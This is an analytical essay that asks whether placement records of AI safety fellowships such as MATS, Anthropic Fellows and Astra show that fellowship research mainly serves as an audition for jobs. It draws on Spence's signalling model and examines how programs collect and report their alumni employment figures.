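# Placement records of AI safety training programs as evidence for the audition model

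## What AI safety fellowships are and why their alumni records matter

An AI safety fellowship is a program, usually three to six months long, in which a junior researcher carries out a project under an experienced mentor. AI safety researchers try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Some run experiments on existing models, for instance to find out when a model deceives its users. Others work on theory, computer security, or the rules governments should set for the companies building the models.

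AI safety fellowships are large relative to the field. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs introductory courses, estimates that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters's audit of 17 programs, cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that research programs will graduate 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026.

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is one of the biggest and best documented programs. It is a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London that has supported researchers since late 2021. In its call for the summer 2026 cohort, which closed in January 2026, MATS counted 446 fellows to date. By August 2026 it counted 631 alumni.

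### One fellow's route through MATS

By 18 January, applicants to the summer 2026 MATS cohort describe their background, pick the broad research areas that interest them, and take a screening test that a language model grades. About 2,200 people apply, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of admissions data from five cohorts. A language model then scores their materials against a rubric. For experimental work, the score combines research skill, technical ability and soft skills. Roughly the top 600 applicants reach the last stage.

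There she applies to "streams", which are research agendas, each with one or more mentors. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares this step to applying to PhD supervisors. Depending on the stream, she may face interviews, coding tests and trial tasks, and the mentors rank the applicants they want. MATS makes about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants, and puts another 63 or so people on a waiting list. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) logged 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to an earlier cohort, including 13 on material for particular streams.

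Many mentors work at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others come from government bodies like the UK AI Security Institute or from nonprofits like Redwood Research. MATS does not pay its mentors. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, wrote in the comments on Thomas-Walters's audit that the program's main client is the mentor rather than the fellow, and that mentors choose the fellows with help from MATS staff.

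Mentors also strongly influence what a fellow works on. MATS's *Summer 2026*, the official page for the cohort, describes a "megastream" of mentors who share one application. Anthropic opens it with a pitch session, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other organizations present projects they would like to see done. Fellows have about a week to try some out and submit their preferences. From the second week, each fellow has a project, and whoever pitched it becomes the primary mentor and makes the main decisions on its milestones. Elsewhere, one mentor of theoretical work agrees on the topic with the fellow by week two, while a cybersecurity stream assigns the direction.

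For the rest of the 12 weeks, our fellow works full time and meets her mentor for at least an hour a week. A research manager from MATS checks on her progress, helps when the project stalls, and can give career advice. She receives a $15,000 stipend, housing, meals and travel, plus $12,000 for compute (rented computing power for experiments on AI models). Across 120 fellows, the stipends and compute budgets alone come to about $3.2 million. The terms have since become more generous. For winter 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and, on technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month for compute.

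The fellow must submit a research plan partway through the program and present a poster at a closing symposium attended by members of the AI safety community. Finishing a paper usually takes longer. Megastream fellows frequently get further funding and mentorship to complete their projects, and they usually produce a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author.

Much of that finishing happens in an extension of 6 to 12 months. To get one, she needs her mentor's endorsement, and reviewers assess her plan and poster without knowing whose they are. About 75% of fellows continue into the extension, and MATS estimates that it makes up about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program. Most fellows therefore spend nine to fifteen months in the "12-week program". Of the 36 fellows in the spring 2024 extension, 75% published results in some form, counting forum posts and code, but conferences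 accepted only 57% of the published work.

A fellow who leaves after the main program can start looking for a job in the last weeks of summer 2026, and one who takes the full extension can start a year later. The search can be short, and MATS tells applicants that Megastream fellows often end up at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI, whose researchers pitched the projects. But 17% of the spring 2024 extension fellows still had no job in December of that year.

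### Employers, independent programs and courses

Some potential employers run their own fellowships. More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on research that fits the company's priorities, choosing from projects pitched by its researchers, with about $15,000 a month for compute. They aim to produce a public output such as a paper. Anthropic reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship and that over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined the company full time. Potential colleagues therefore supervise the fellows' research, and the company can review months of a fellow's work before making an offer.

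OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot of the same type in April, to run from September 2026 to February 2027. It expects each fellow to produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, dataset or benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). OpenAI provides mentors and credits for using its models, but no access to its internal systems.

MATS is independent in the sense that no single employer runs it, and so is Astra, a five-month fellowship at the Berkeley research center of Constellation, another AI safety organization. Astra fellows receive $8,400 a month, and those doing experimental work get about $15,000 a month for compute. Employers are still closely involved in Astra. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists mentors from Redwood, OpenAI, Anthropic and the policy research organization RAND, among others. It says that many fellows will probably join a participating organization,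 and it offers "placement services" that connect others with openings elsewhere. Astra also overlaps with employer-run programs. Several of its mentors from OpenAI and Anthropic take part through fellowships that their companies run jointly with Constellation, and OpenAI's fellows can use desks in the same building.

A third group of programs takes people at an earlier stage and mostly teaches them. ARENA is a five-week course in London, with an optional first week of basics. Participants learn to study models' inner workings, train models with reinforcement learning, and test what models can do, and they finish with a short project of their own. The May–June 2026 round drew 571 applications, and 26 people completed it. One of ARENA's four criteria for success is whether it speeds up participants' move into AI safety careers. The next step is often another program. ARENA lists alumni who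 went on to MATS and two other fellowships, as well as alumni who became engineers at safety organizations.

BlueDot Impact works at a much larger scale, with online courses of 25 to 40 hours and more than 10,000 alumni. After its technical course, people can apply for a "Project Sprint" to work with an expert on a contribution to the field. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* recommends the sprint as the way many alumni build their first "portfolio piece". Portfolios are for showing to employers, so even at this stage the organizers present research partly as something that helps people get hired.

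### Papers and jobs

The visible results of research fellowships are papers and alumni in jobs. The courses produce fewer papers, but they also cite where their graduates work. A program's placement record is its data on where alumni work after the program ends, and programs tend to display it prominently. The first figure on the MATS application page is the 75% of earlier alumni who now work in the field. Below that, the page lists more than 215 publications, with about 17,000 citations.

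Funders pay attention to careers as well. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, an article from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues for projects that bring people into AI safety or train them, based partly on a survey by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety. Of several hundred people in the field, over 60% named a specific project of this kind as one of the most important factors in how they chose their path. This result is evidence about how people came to their work, but it reveals little about the value of any research they did along the way.

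Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who has donated to MATS and advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on grants, reasons in a similar way. Introducing The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Kidd, he began with the 446 alumni, "working at nearly every AI safety organization you can name". He praised the fellows' papers too, further down the list. (MATS also sponsors the podcast, though Labenz said that this episode was not part of the deal.)

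Critics dispute the figures but largely accept jobs as the outcome to measure. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, puts spending on the talent programs at $70 million or more so far. Her main complaint is that none of the 17 programs has published a comparison of its alumni with similar people who did not attend. Yet the main outcome she proposes for a better study is whether someone works full time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publication as the second outcome.

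This leaves unclear whether the papers fellows write matter for their findings or because they get the fellows hired.

Some fellowship research is clearly useful in itself. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safety measures. Anthropic calls that work a key component of the safeguards it put in place when it released more capable models. Whether or not anyone builds on a paper, it can also help persuade a hiring manager that its author is able to pick a question and finish the work. The audition model is the view that fellowship research has its effect mainly through hiring.

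Whether that view is right should affect which projects fellows do. If the findings matter most, a mentor should favor questions whose answers developers or governments need, even if the work is slow or likely to end in a negative result. If the project is mainly an audition, the mentor should favor one that a newcomer can finish in a few months and that makes the newcomer's own contribution visible. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected the project lists published by four programs and called fellowship projects "more like a bet than a menu". He read them as signs of where the field is betting on training its next researchers. But the lists don't make clear whether projects were chosen for their findings or as auditions, because a bet on a research question can look the same as a bet on a person.

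Program length is another practical matter. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, which it said would expand capacity, and set its autumn program at 10 weeks. Its new MATS Residency lasts 6 to 24 months because, MATS says, foundational problems often take years of sustained work. If a mentor can judge a fellow well after ten weeks, an audition needs little more time, and the money for a long extension could pay for more fellows instead. But research that other people will use may well need the longer stay, and a fellow may still be learning a great deal in the sixth month.

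Kidd describes the main goal of MATS as getting talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. Judged by that goal, how soon a fellow starts a job matters more than how many people use the fellow's paper, and a program could succeed even if hardly anyone read its papers. A funder who thought they were paying for research results would want to know who had used those results.

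## What the audition model claims, and the accounts it competes with

The audition model claims that fellowship research helps its authors get hired, and that this help is worth more than anything other people do with the findings. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. For example, a paper that gets its author a job at Anthropic may also change how ten other teams run their experiments, in which case the job may be the smaller part of the paper's value.

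Research can also get a fellow hired in two different ways. An employer can read the paper, or can rely on the person who watched the fellow write it.

### The paper form and the observation form

In the paper form of the model, a hiring manager who has never met the candidate reads the finished paper, or just sees it on a résumé, and concludes that the author is a capable researcher. Economists call this signalling, which means showing a hidden quality by doing something that people without it would find too difficult. Neel Nanda, who runs a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, told 80,000 Hours something similar, though he was talking about emails from strangers rather than job applications. He is more interested in a particular paper the sender has helped with, or a software library they have contributed to, than in the name of their lab.

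In the observation form of the audition model, the paper is a by-product. A mentor spends months with the fellow, sees how she reacts when an experiment fails and how much help she needs, and then hires her or vouches for her to someone else. This is screening, which means learning about a candidate by testing or watching them. A fellow whose hypothesis turns out to be false can still be hired or recommended. In an employer-run fellowship like Anthropic's, the company may decide whether to hire a fellow before there is a paper to read.

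MATS has come close to stating the observation form. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders on behalf of MATS about the people they need. He calls direct collaboration, backed by a reference from someone whose standards the employer knows, the "dominant hiring signal", and rates it above credentials, interviews and publications. He explains that organizations have too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they need to avoid hiring mistakes. Teichman describes the work as a synthesis of impressions, and MATS has a stake in the answer because its fellowships provide months of observation.

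Some of the organizations went further and suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Teichman writes that the "value proposition is purely identification". Organizations also told him that they wanted more time with candidates, because a three-month project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. These requests may be compatible, since four weeks could be enough to see whether someone fits a team but not whether they can set their own direction. Either way, the employers want to use the project to assess the person.

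Kidd gives the fellow's paper a larger role. In January 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS gives its fellows credibility through the mentor's reference, the selection process and a paper in the fellow's own name. He added that in many cases MATS on a résumé won't be enough if the fellow didn't produce a strong piece of work there. That is hard to reconcile with the observation form, in which a good reference should make up for a missing paper. Perhaps the paper matters more when the employer doesn't know the mentor and has to judge the fellow by published work instead of asking.

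### Spence's signalling model

The theory behind the paper form comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). An employer usually can't tell how productive applicants are before hiring them, and may not find out for some time afterwards, so Spence compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket. The employer has to go by the characteristics it can see. Applicants can't change some of these, such as their age. They can change others, such as their education, at a cost, and Spence calls these signals.

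A signal separates good candidates from bad ones only if the good ones can produce it more easily. Suppose that a strong candidate needs 3 months of effort to write a paper and a weak one needs 9, and that the job is worth 6 months of effort to either of them. Employers believe that anyone with a paper is strong, and they hire only people with papers. The strong candidate writes one because the job is worth 3 months more than the effort (6 − 3). The weak candidate doesn't try because the effort would exceed the job's value by 3 months (9 − 6). Everyone the employers hire is therefore strong, which confirms their belief, and next year's candidates face the same choice. Spence calls such a self-confirming arrangement an equilibrium.

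In this example, nobody learned anything by writing the paper, because the strong candidate was already strong. Spence's own example works the same way. One group of workers produces 1 and the other 2, however much education they get, and education costs the less productive group twice as much.

The sorting fails if the job is worth too much or a paper takes too little effort. If the job were worth 10 months of effort, the weak candidate would gain a month by writing a paper, so everyone would write one and employers would learn nothing from it. The same would happen if a fellowship supplied enough mentoring, computing power and money to halve the effort for everybody. A paper would then take the strong candidate 1.5 months and the weak one 4.5, both less than the 6 months the job is worth. So a program that helps all its fellows publish may make their publications less informative, which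 gives employers more reason to ask the mentor.

AI tools could have a similar effect. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that language models are very good at making a field easier to enter. But Teichman heard that senior engineers benefit far more from AI coding tools than junior ones, who often accept badly designed code. If research works the same way, a weak candidate may still need more than 6 months to produce a good paper, and such a paper would still set its author apart.

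Spence also showed that there can be infinitely many equilibria. In the fellowship example, employers could demand a paper almost twice as hard, which would take the strong candidate just under 6 months and the weak one just under 18, and still hire exactly the same people. The extra effort would be wasted unless someone used the results. Spence points out that signalling can leave even the more productive group worse off than they would be without it.

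In Spence's example, the employer pays all workers what it expects them to produce, so signalling changes who earns more without changing total output. Safety organizations, by contrast, have a limited number of posts, so a signal is valuable to them if it puts a better researcher into a post that a worse one would otherwise have filled.

Employers also differ in how well they can assess workers directly, and Kurlat and Scheuer's *Signaling to Experts* extends Spence's model to account for this. Both forms of the audition model can hold in such a market, because a mentor has direct information about the fellow, while an employer with no connection to the program depends more on the fellow's paper.

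### Four other accounts

The most obvious alternative is the direct-use account, in which a fellowship paper matters because others adopt its method or act on its findings, as Anthropic did with one fellow's technique for responding to jailbreaks. A supporter of the audition model can accept that this happens and still doubt that such papers account for most of the value.

Alternatively, fellowships may teach people to do research, and employers then hire them for that skill. This account is easy to confuse with the audition model because the research leads to a job in both. The two accounts differ on whether the project made the fellow a better researcher or only showed how good she already was.

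MATS staff have argued for the skills account. In the discussion under *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), they wrote that they expected more impact from fellows' later research and careers than from the research done during the program, which also fits the audition model. But they added that they were often excited about the research "as a means for scholars to become better researchers", and that some mentors play down output and encourage fellows to change direction often to develop better judgment. This practice fits the skills account better, because a fellow who keeps dropping projects may learn a lot but have little to show an employer.

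Nanda takes a similar view of his own mentoring, telling applicants in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* that his "core goal is to teach" them to do great research in his field. Five of his eight fellows in one cohort arrived with little experience of that field, and he says they were doing very well by the middle of the program. Of the roughly 50 junior researchers he has mentored, seven now do this kind of research at frontier developers. These figures don't show how much of their success came from teaching and how much from selection, since he also chose the fellows.

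MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and asked how the program had helped them. The most common answer was research or technical skill (32 respondents), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). But MATS concluded that the main benefits were "connections and validation". The answers support that conclusion only if the résumé, connection and reference counts are added together, which gives 75 mentions, some from the same people. Alumni chose whether to respond, and MATS thinks the sample leans heavily toward engaged and successful ones. Alumni are also in a better position to know what they learned than why an employer picked them.

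In a third account, the author brings the method to an employer. Papers leave out much of what makes a technique work, such as which settings matter, which results were flukes, and how to adapt the code to a bigger model. The author brings all of this knowledge to the job. The content of the research matters here, as it does in the direct-use account, but it reaches its users when they hire the author.

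Finally, the fellows might have been hired anyway. MATS is very selective, and the people it accepts tend to have impressive records already. Kidd disputed this explanation in a reply to a piece by the research group Arb, at a time when MATS accepted about 15% of applicants. He wrote that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find better options, and that fellows with earlier safety experience generally thought MATS was significantly better than what they would otherwise have done. His evidence shows that capable people can lack good options without a program, but not how many of them still lacked good options a year or two later.

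The accounts imply different consequences if a fellow finishes her project but a dispute over confidential data keeps the paper from ever appearing. If the paper form is right, her job prospects suffer, because outside employers have nothing to read. If the observation form is right, they hardly change, because her mentor can still vouch for her. They also hardly change if employers hire fellows for the skills they gained or to acquire their methods, since she still has both, or if she would have been hired anyway. On the direct-use account, the researchers who would have built on her results lose the most.

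### What a paper is worth

The following identity keeps these effects apart:

value of a paper = D + (p1 − p0) × W

According to the audition model, a paper's career value is larger than its direct influence, D. Direct influence is what the paper changes in other people's research, products or policy, regardless of who employs the authors. Career value is (p1 − p0) × W, where p1 is the author's chance of getting a given job with the paper, p0 is the chance without it, and W is how much more the author achieves in the job than the next-best candidate would have.

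Suppose a paper raises its author's chance of a job from 40% to 60%. If she gets the job, she stays for five years and does work that would have taken the runner-up 80 months, so W is 80 − 60, or 20 months. The paper's career value is then 0.2 × 20, or 4 months of research. If the paper also saves other researchers 3 months in total, the audition model is right by a small margin. But if her chance without the paper was really 50%, the career value drops to 2 months and the model is wrong. Crediting the paper with all five years of her work would overstate its value, because she might have got the job without it and someone else would have filled the post if she hadn't.

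In the observation form, the identity has to cover the whole project, because the months of work the mentor watches may add a great deal to p1, while the finished paper adds little if she has already made up her mind.

Timing is a further complication. In the same reply to Arb, Kidd explained that MATS emphasizes "acceleration over conversion", meaning that it tries to speed up people who are already heading into the field. Three years later, an accelerated fellow might have the same chance of holding a safety job with or without the program, so p1 − p0 would be zero. But she would have started a year sooner, and her career value should include what she achieved in that year.

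A placement rate, the share of alumni who hold a certain kind of job on a certain date, measures none of these quantities. At best it estimates the average p1, and only if every fellow wrote a paper. The hypothetical programs below all place 80% of their fellows. D, W and career value are measured in months of research per paper.

| Program | Placement rate | p0 | W | Career value | D | Larger part |
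|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 20 | 1 | 3 | Direct influence |
| B | 80% | 40% | 20 | 8 | 3 | Career value |
| C | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.8 | 3 | Direct influence |

Program A admits people who were likely to get jobs anyway. Program C helps its fellows as much as program B does, but they take jobs that would otherwise have gone to people who are nearly as good. The audition model is true only of program B, and nobody could identify program B from the placement rates.

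W may be the hardest of the three quantities to estimate, and Kidd's statements about the job market offer support for both a large and a small W. He told The Cognitive Revolution that hiring managers have money and a clear need for staff, but that candidates don't meet their bar. If so, the next-best candidate is often much worse or doesn't exist, and W is large. But if many rejected MATS applicants are very proficient, as he wrote to Arb, there should be good substitutes for at least some fellows. Both statements could be true if proficient people need a fellowship to reach the bar, but then the training deserves some of the credit.

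### Cases on the boundary

Some papers are used because their authors were hired. Suppose a frontier developer hires a fellow who wrote a paper on detecting deception in language models, and a year later it runs her detector on every model it trains. The benefit belongs in D if the developer would have adopted the detector after reading the paper, even with her working elsewhere, and in W if it needed her there to make the method work.

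Even then, "audition" describes the case poorly. An equally impressive paper on a useless topic would have got her the same job but left the company without a detector. A test of the audition model should therefore split W into the part that depends on the paper's topic and the part that comes from hiring a capable person. Otherwise a paper could count as a mere audition even if the author's employer uses it every day.

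A paper can also create the job. A nonprofit might read a fellow's results, decide to start a team on the topic, and hire the fellow to lead it. The new line of research counts as direct influence, because the paper's content changed the nonprofit's plans. Career value includes only the advantage of having this fellow lead the team instead of the next-best candidate.

Sometimes the idea for a paper came from the mentor. In the 2023 discussion with MATS staff, a reader warned that a fellow might have great output only because the mentor had handed over ready-made projects. A paper from such a project may be very useful to others, so D is unaffected, but it is weak evidence that the fellow can find good questions. The mentor can tell who had the idea, but an outside employer can't tell from the author list, which is one reason to expect the mentor's reference to carry more weight than the paper.

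The career of Nina Panickssery, whom MATS features among its alumni, fits nearly all of the accounts. According to MATS, she was in the summer 2023 cohort and was mentored by Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic. Her project led to *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, a paper on changing a model's behavior by adjusting its internal activity while it runs. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports that the paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading language-processing conference, and that she joined Anthropic as a research scientist after the program.

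Hubinger had a chance to watch Panickssery work and could have recommended her. Anthropic could also have read the paper. The conference took place about a year after her cohort, so the prize can have helped her get the job only if Anthropic made its offer after the conference. Meta had released Llama 2 for anyone to download, so outside researchers could try the method without her, and whatever they gained from it counts toward D. She may also have brought the method to Anthropic. Panickssery credits MATS with helping her to "rapidly upskill", which supports the skills account. She has since mentored several cohorts at MATS and SPAR, another research program, which adds to the value of hiring her if the next-best candidate would have done less mentoring.

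Her entry in a placement record would be the same under each account, so telling them apart would require knowing what Hubinger told his colleagues, when the company made its offer, and whether anyone there uses the method.

### The argument from placement records

Someone who wants to support the audition model with placement records has to argue roughly as follows:

1. A large share of alumni get jobs in AI safety.
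2. They get those jobs because of the research they did in the program.
3. Other people make little use of that research.
4. Therefore, the research matters mainly as an audition.

Checking the claim that many alumni get jobs requires knowing how many people started the program, what each was doing on a given date, and which jobs qualify. MATS puts the share at 75%. Even if the true figure were somewhat lower, the claim would probably still be the safest step in the argument.

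Showing that fellows were hired because of their research requires a comparison. Applicants rejected with scores just below the admission cutoff can help show what difference the program makes, but they can't isolate the effect of the research, because fellows also get contacts, advice and a well-known name on their résumés. Employers could test the role of the research more directly by assessing the same applications with and without the fellowship paper. To test the observation form of the audition model, they could assess applications with and without the mentor's reference.

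Even clear evidence that fellows were hired because of their research would not show that the project served as an audition, since it may have trained them to be better researchers. Telling the two apart would require measuring fellows' ability before and after the program, or finding out whether employers value the project for what it taught fellows or for what it revealed about their ability.

Testing the claim that others make little use of the research requires evidence of uptake, meaning documented use of a method or finding by people other than its authors. The publications that MATS lists average about 79 citations each, and their h-index is 59, meaning that 59 of them have at least 59 citations each. These high counts are some evidence that the work matters beyond its authors' careers, but citations are a loose measure of use because many are passing mentions.

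Influence may also be spread unevenly across papers, which an average doesn't show. Imagine a program that produces 100 papers, each with a career value of 2 months. Nobody uses 98 of them, and the other two save researchers 200 months each. The audition model is true of 98 papers out of 100, yet the program's direct influence (400 months) is twice its total career value (200 months). Sampling a few typical papers would miss the two that produced all of that influence. A mentor advising a typical fellow might reasonably treat the project as an audition, but a funder looking at the whole program should care more about the rare paper that others use.

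The conclusion also depends on what the jobs are worth, which none of the premises covers. If the next-best candidates are just as good, an author can get a job through a paper that still has almost no career value. The employer matters too. In the comments on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, one reader acknowledged that getting great people into the companies that build the largest models is important, but asked whether the most impactful thing a training program could do was really "serving as an upskilling program for the scaling labs", meaning those companies. Someone who believes that additional staff there mainly speed up the development of dangerous AI would make W negative and consider a successful audition harmful.

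## What the programs report, and how they collect it

A figure like the 75% that MATS advertises requires staff to find out what several hundred alumni are doing and decide which of their jobs are in AI safety. Staff can ask the alumni, look them up online, or rely on what they already know.

### Asking the alumni

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programs, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 35 (49%) said they were "working/interning on AI alignment/control", which means trying to give AI systems the right goals or to limit the damage from systems with the wrong ones. Another 21 (29%) were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) was working or interning on AI capabilities, which means making models more powerful. MATS opens its report with a figure of 78%, which combines the independent researchers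 with those working or interning on alignment/control.

Alumni can report things that outsiders rarely see, such as how far they got with a job application. Since the program, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and passed the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer. Even if all 39 people who got that far gave details, only about 25 accepted a job, fewer than the 35 who were working or interning on alignment. The others may have been interns or PhD students, or started their own organizations. "Working/interning" therefore seems to include more than jobs won in open competition.

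MATS also asked how the program had helped people through these hiring rounds. In response, 49% cited greater research or technical skill, 38% cited career capital that employers could easily recognize, and 8% said MATS had not contributed. One alum cited both skills and career capital, writing that the skills they built and the workshop paper they produced "led directly" to a job in alignment.

A survey also relies on alumni to classify themselves. One respondent was a postdoctoral researcher on topics unrelated to alignment who still thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had just finished an introductory course and was working on a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program. MATS published these descriptions without the categories the respondents had chosen, and more than one category could reasonably fit either person.

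Small decisions about whom to include can change the results too. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents, or five people, worked on capabilities. It then removed two who had not completed a program in the period under study and two who had first answered in September 2024, too late for its statistics, which left one. Adding the two late respondents back would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS argued that this would be misleading because several other alumni had also answered late.

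### Looking them up

In the discussion under the survey results, MATS staff wrote that they were separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, because the survey data were incomplete and the information was usually public. Someone with a list of names can check LinkedIn profiles and personal websites, include people who would never answer a survey, and check again a year later.

An outside researcher examined whether 647 current and former fellows of nine programs worked in AI safety, using AI tools to extract the data and then judging each case individually. About a third of the fellows (218) came from MATS, and 118 came from GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI. The smaller programs included the Tarbell fellowship for journalists, with 21 people. Roughly 80% of the fellows worked in AI safety, about the same share as MATS was reporting for its own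 alumni.

When a reader was surprised that the share was so high, the researcher replied that they had used no formal definition and had made the judgments by eye. The dataset's introduction describes the results as a rough guide to direction. Without a definition, readers can't tell how the researcher treated a Tarbell alum who covers AI for a newspaper, or a postdoc who thinks about alignment in their spare time. Current fellows may also have raised the share, unless the researcher excluded them, because anyone doing a safety fellowship is working on AI safety during it.

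The match with MATS's own figure is only mild support for it, because MATS fellows make up a third of the dataset and both counts may depend on similarly generous readings of the same profiles.

Profiles usually give an employer and a job title, but often no team. A "research engineer" at Google DeepMind might study deception in language models or make a chatbot respond faster. The researcher estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier developers but were not explicitly on a safety team. That figure would wrongly include safety researchers with vague job titles. Independent researchers are even harder to classify, because a person with a year's funding and a person living on savings can describe themselves in the same words.

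### Relying on staff

Program staff hear about signed offers, team transfers and expiring grants, often before these appear on public profiles. They know most about the alumni who stay in touch.

Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety roles, but does not explain how it counted. Its staff could probably have named many of those jobs without a survey, because they help fellows find positions and their Berkeley center receives more than 300 visitors a week, many from the field. The employers Constellation lists include Redwood, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are.

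An employer that runs its own fellowship has much better information about its own hires. Anthropic can check which former fellows are on its payroll, so its figure of over 35% for fellows who joined the company full time to work on AI safety should be accurate. For other employers, it says only that it has supported "many more" fellows into full-time safety work, which isn't enough to calculate the program's overall placement rate.

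Programs can also combine these methods. About five months after its spring 2024 extension, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36 fellows and drew on discussions with its own staff. The sample is small, but the account is unusually detailed and includes fellows who had failed to get the jobs they wanted.

### The published figures

MATS has applied its best-known figure, 80%, to different groups of alumni. In a call for applications to the summer 2026 cohort, MATS wrote that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, without limiting the figure to particular graduation years. Eric Dhan, an operations generalist at MATS, announced the same intake on a mailing list and applied the figure only to alumni who had graduated before 2025. MATS had also limited it to pre-2025 graduates in its call for the previous cohort, where it added that the 80% included more than 200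 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other organizations. The pre-2025 group must therefore have contained at least 250 people.

Anthropic has published a hiring figure and a range for the share of fellows who received job offers. In a May advertisement for its fellowship, Anthropic (2026) said that 25–50% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer.

In the table below, the counts for the two MATS surveys follow from the published percentages and the number of replies.

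| Program | Result | Out of | Date | What counted | Type of document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programs | 35 (49%) | 72 respondents | Early to mid 2024 | Working or interning on alignment or control | Survey report |
| Same survey | 21 (29%) | 72 respondents | Early to mid 2024 | Independent alignment research | Survey report |
| Same survey | 1 (1.4%) | 72 respondents | Early to mid 2024 | Working or interning on capabilities | Survey report |
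| MATS, spring 2024 extension | 11 (61%) | 18 respondents | December 2024 | Full-time work on AI safety | Retrospective |
| MATS, all alumni | About 80% | Not given; 446 fellows to date | Call closing January 2026 | Working directly in AI safety or security | Call for applications |
| MATS, graduates before 2025 | 80% | Not given; at least 250 | Call closing January 2026 | Working directly in AI safety or security | Mailing-list announcement |
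| MATS, graduates before 2026 | 75% | Not given | August 2026 | Working in AI safety or security | Call for applications |
| Anthropic Fellows | 25–50% | Fellows in previous cohorts; number not given | May 2026 | Received a full-time offer | Job advertisement |
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 35% | Fellows from past cohorts; number not given | Autumn 2026 | Joined Anthropic full time to work on AI safety | Call for applications |
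| Constellation, Astra's first cohort | Over 80% | Not given | Not given | Full-time AI safety role | Program page |
| Nine programs, outside dataset | About 80% | 647 current and former fellows | Not given | One researcher's judgment | Forum post |

All the figures without a clear denominator come from documents written to attract applicants. The omission isn't improper, since a call for applications has little room for methods, but readers can't check a percentage without knowing how many people it describes. In a small program, a few people can also change the percentage a lot. If Astra's first cohort had 20 fellows, one person changing jobs would move the rate by five points.

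The 78% from the 2024 survey and the later 80% may not measure the same thing. More than a third of the people counted in the 78% were independent researchers, and MATS doesn't say in its calls whether "working directly in AI safety/security" includes them. If it does, the placement rate has hardly changed, but if it doesn't, the comparable 2024 figure is 49% and the rate has risen a great deal.

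The drop from 80% to 75% is also hard to interpret. Recent graduates could account for all of it. Suppose 300 people graduated before 2025 and 150 during 2025. If 80% of the older group (240 people) still worked in the field, a combined rate of 75% (about 338 of 450) would leave 98 from the newer group, or 65%. A lower rate among recent graduates would not be surprising. Most fellows take the extension, so some who started in 2025 had little time to look for a job before August 2026, and it's unclear whether MATS counts fellows in the extension as graduates. Alternatively, some older alumni may have left the field. Separate rates for each graduation year would show which group accounts for the drop.

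In a call for its autumn 2026 program, MATS again gave a figure of 80% for people who graduated before 2025, although its total count of researchers had grown from about 450 to more than 500. Either it checked the same group again and found the same share, or it reused an earlier count.

Anthropic's two figures are compatible, since 35% falls within the range of 25–50%, which presumably describes differences between cohorts. But offers and hires are different outcomes. A fellow who declines Anthropic's offer and joins a nonprofit is counted among the offers but not the hires. The offer rate is more useful for testing the audition model, because an offer is better evidence of how the company judged a fellow's work. However, fellows who left without an offer may not have wanted one.

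### How the definition changes the rate

The placement rate among the 18 people who replied after the spring 2024 extension depends heavily on what counts as a placement. MATS found that 61% were working full time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. Six were independent researchers, four were pursuing PhDs and three had no employment. The MATS report is inconsistent about jobs at organizations, giving 6% at technical safety organizations in the summary but about 17% at "established orgs" in a later passage. The higher figure fits the other categories, since three people at established organizations, one founder and one person building skills in industry bring the total to 18.

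| What counts as a placement | People | Placement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any work on AI safety | 15 of 18 | 83% |
| Full-time work on AI safety | 11 of 18 | 61% |
| A job at an established organization | 3 of 18 | 17% |
| A job at a technical safety organization | 1 of 18 | 6% |

A program could truthfully advertise any of these rates. Eighteen people are too few to represent all MATS alumni, and the job market in late 2024 differed from that of 2026. Still, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far larger than the differences between programs that an applicant might compare.

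Most of that gap comes from independent researchers, who were working on safety without an employer. Excluding them lowers the rate in the larger 2024 survey from 78% to 49%.

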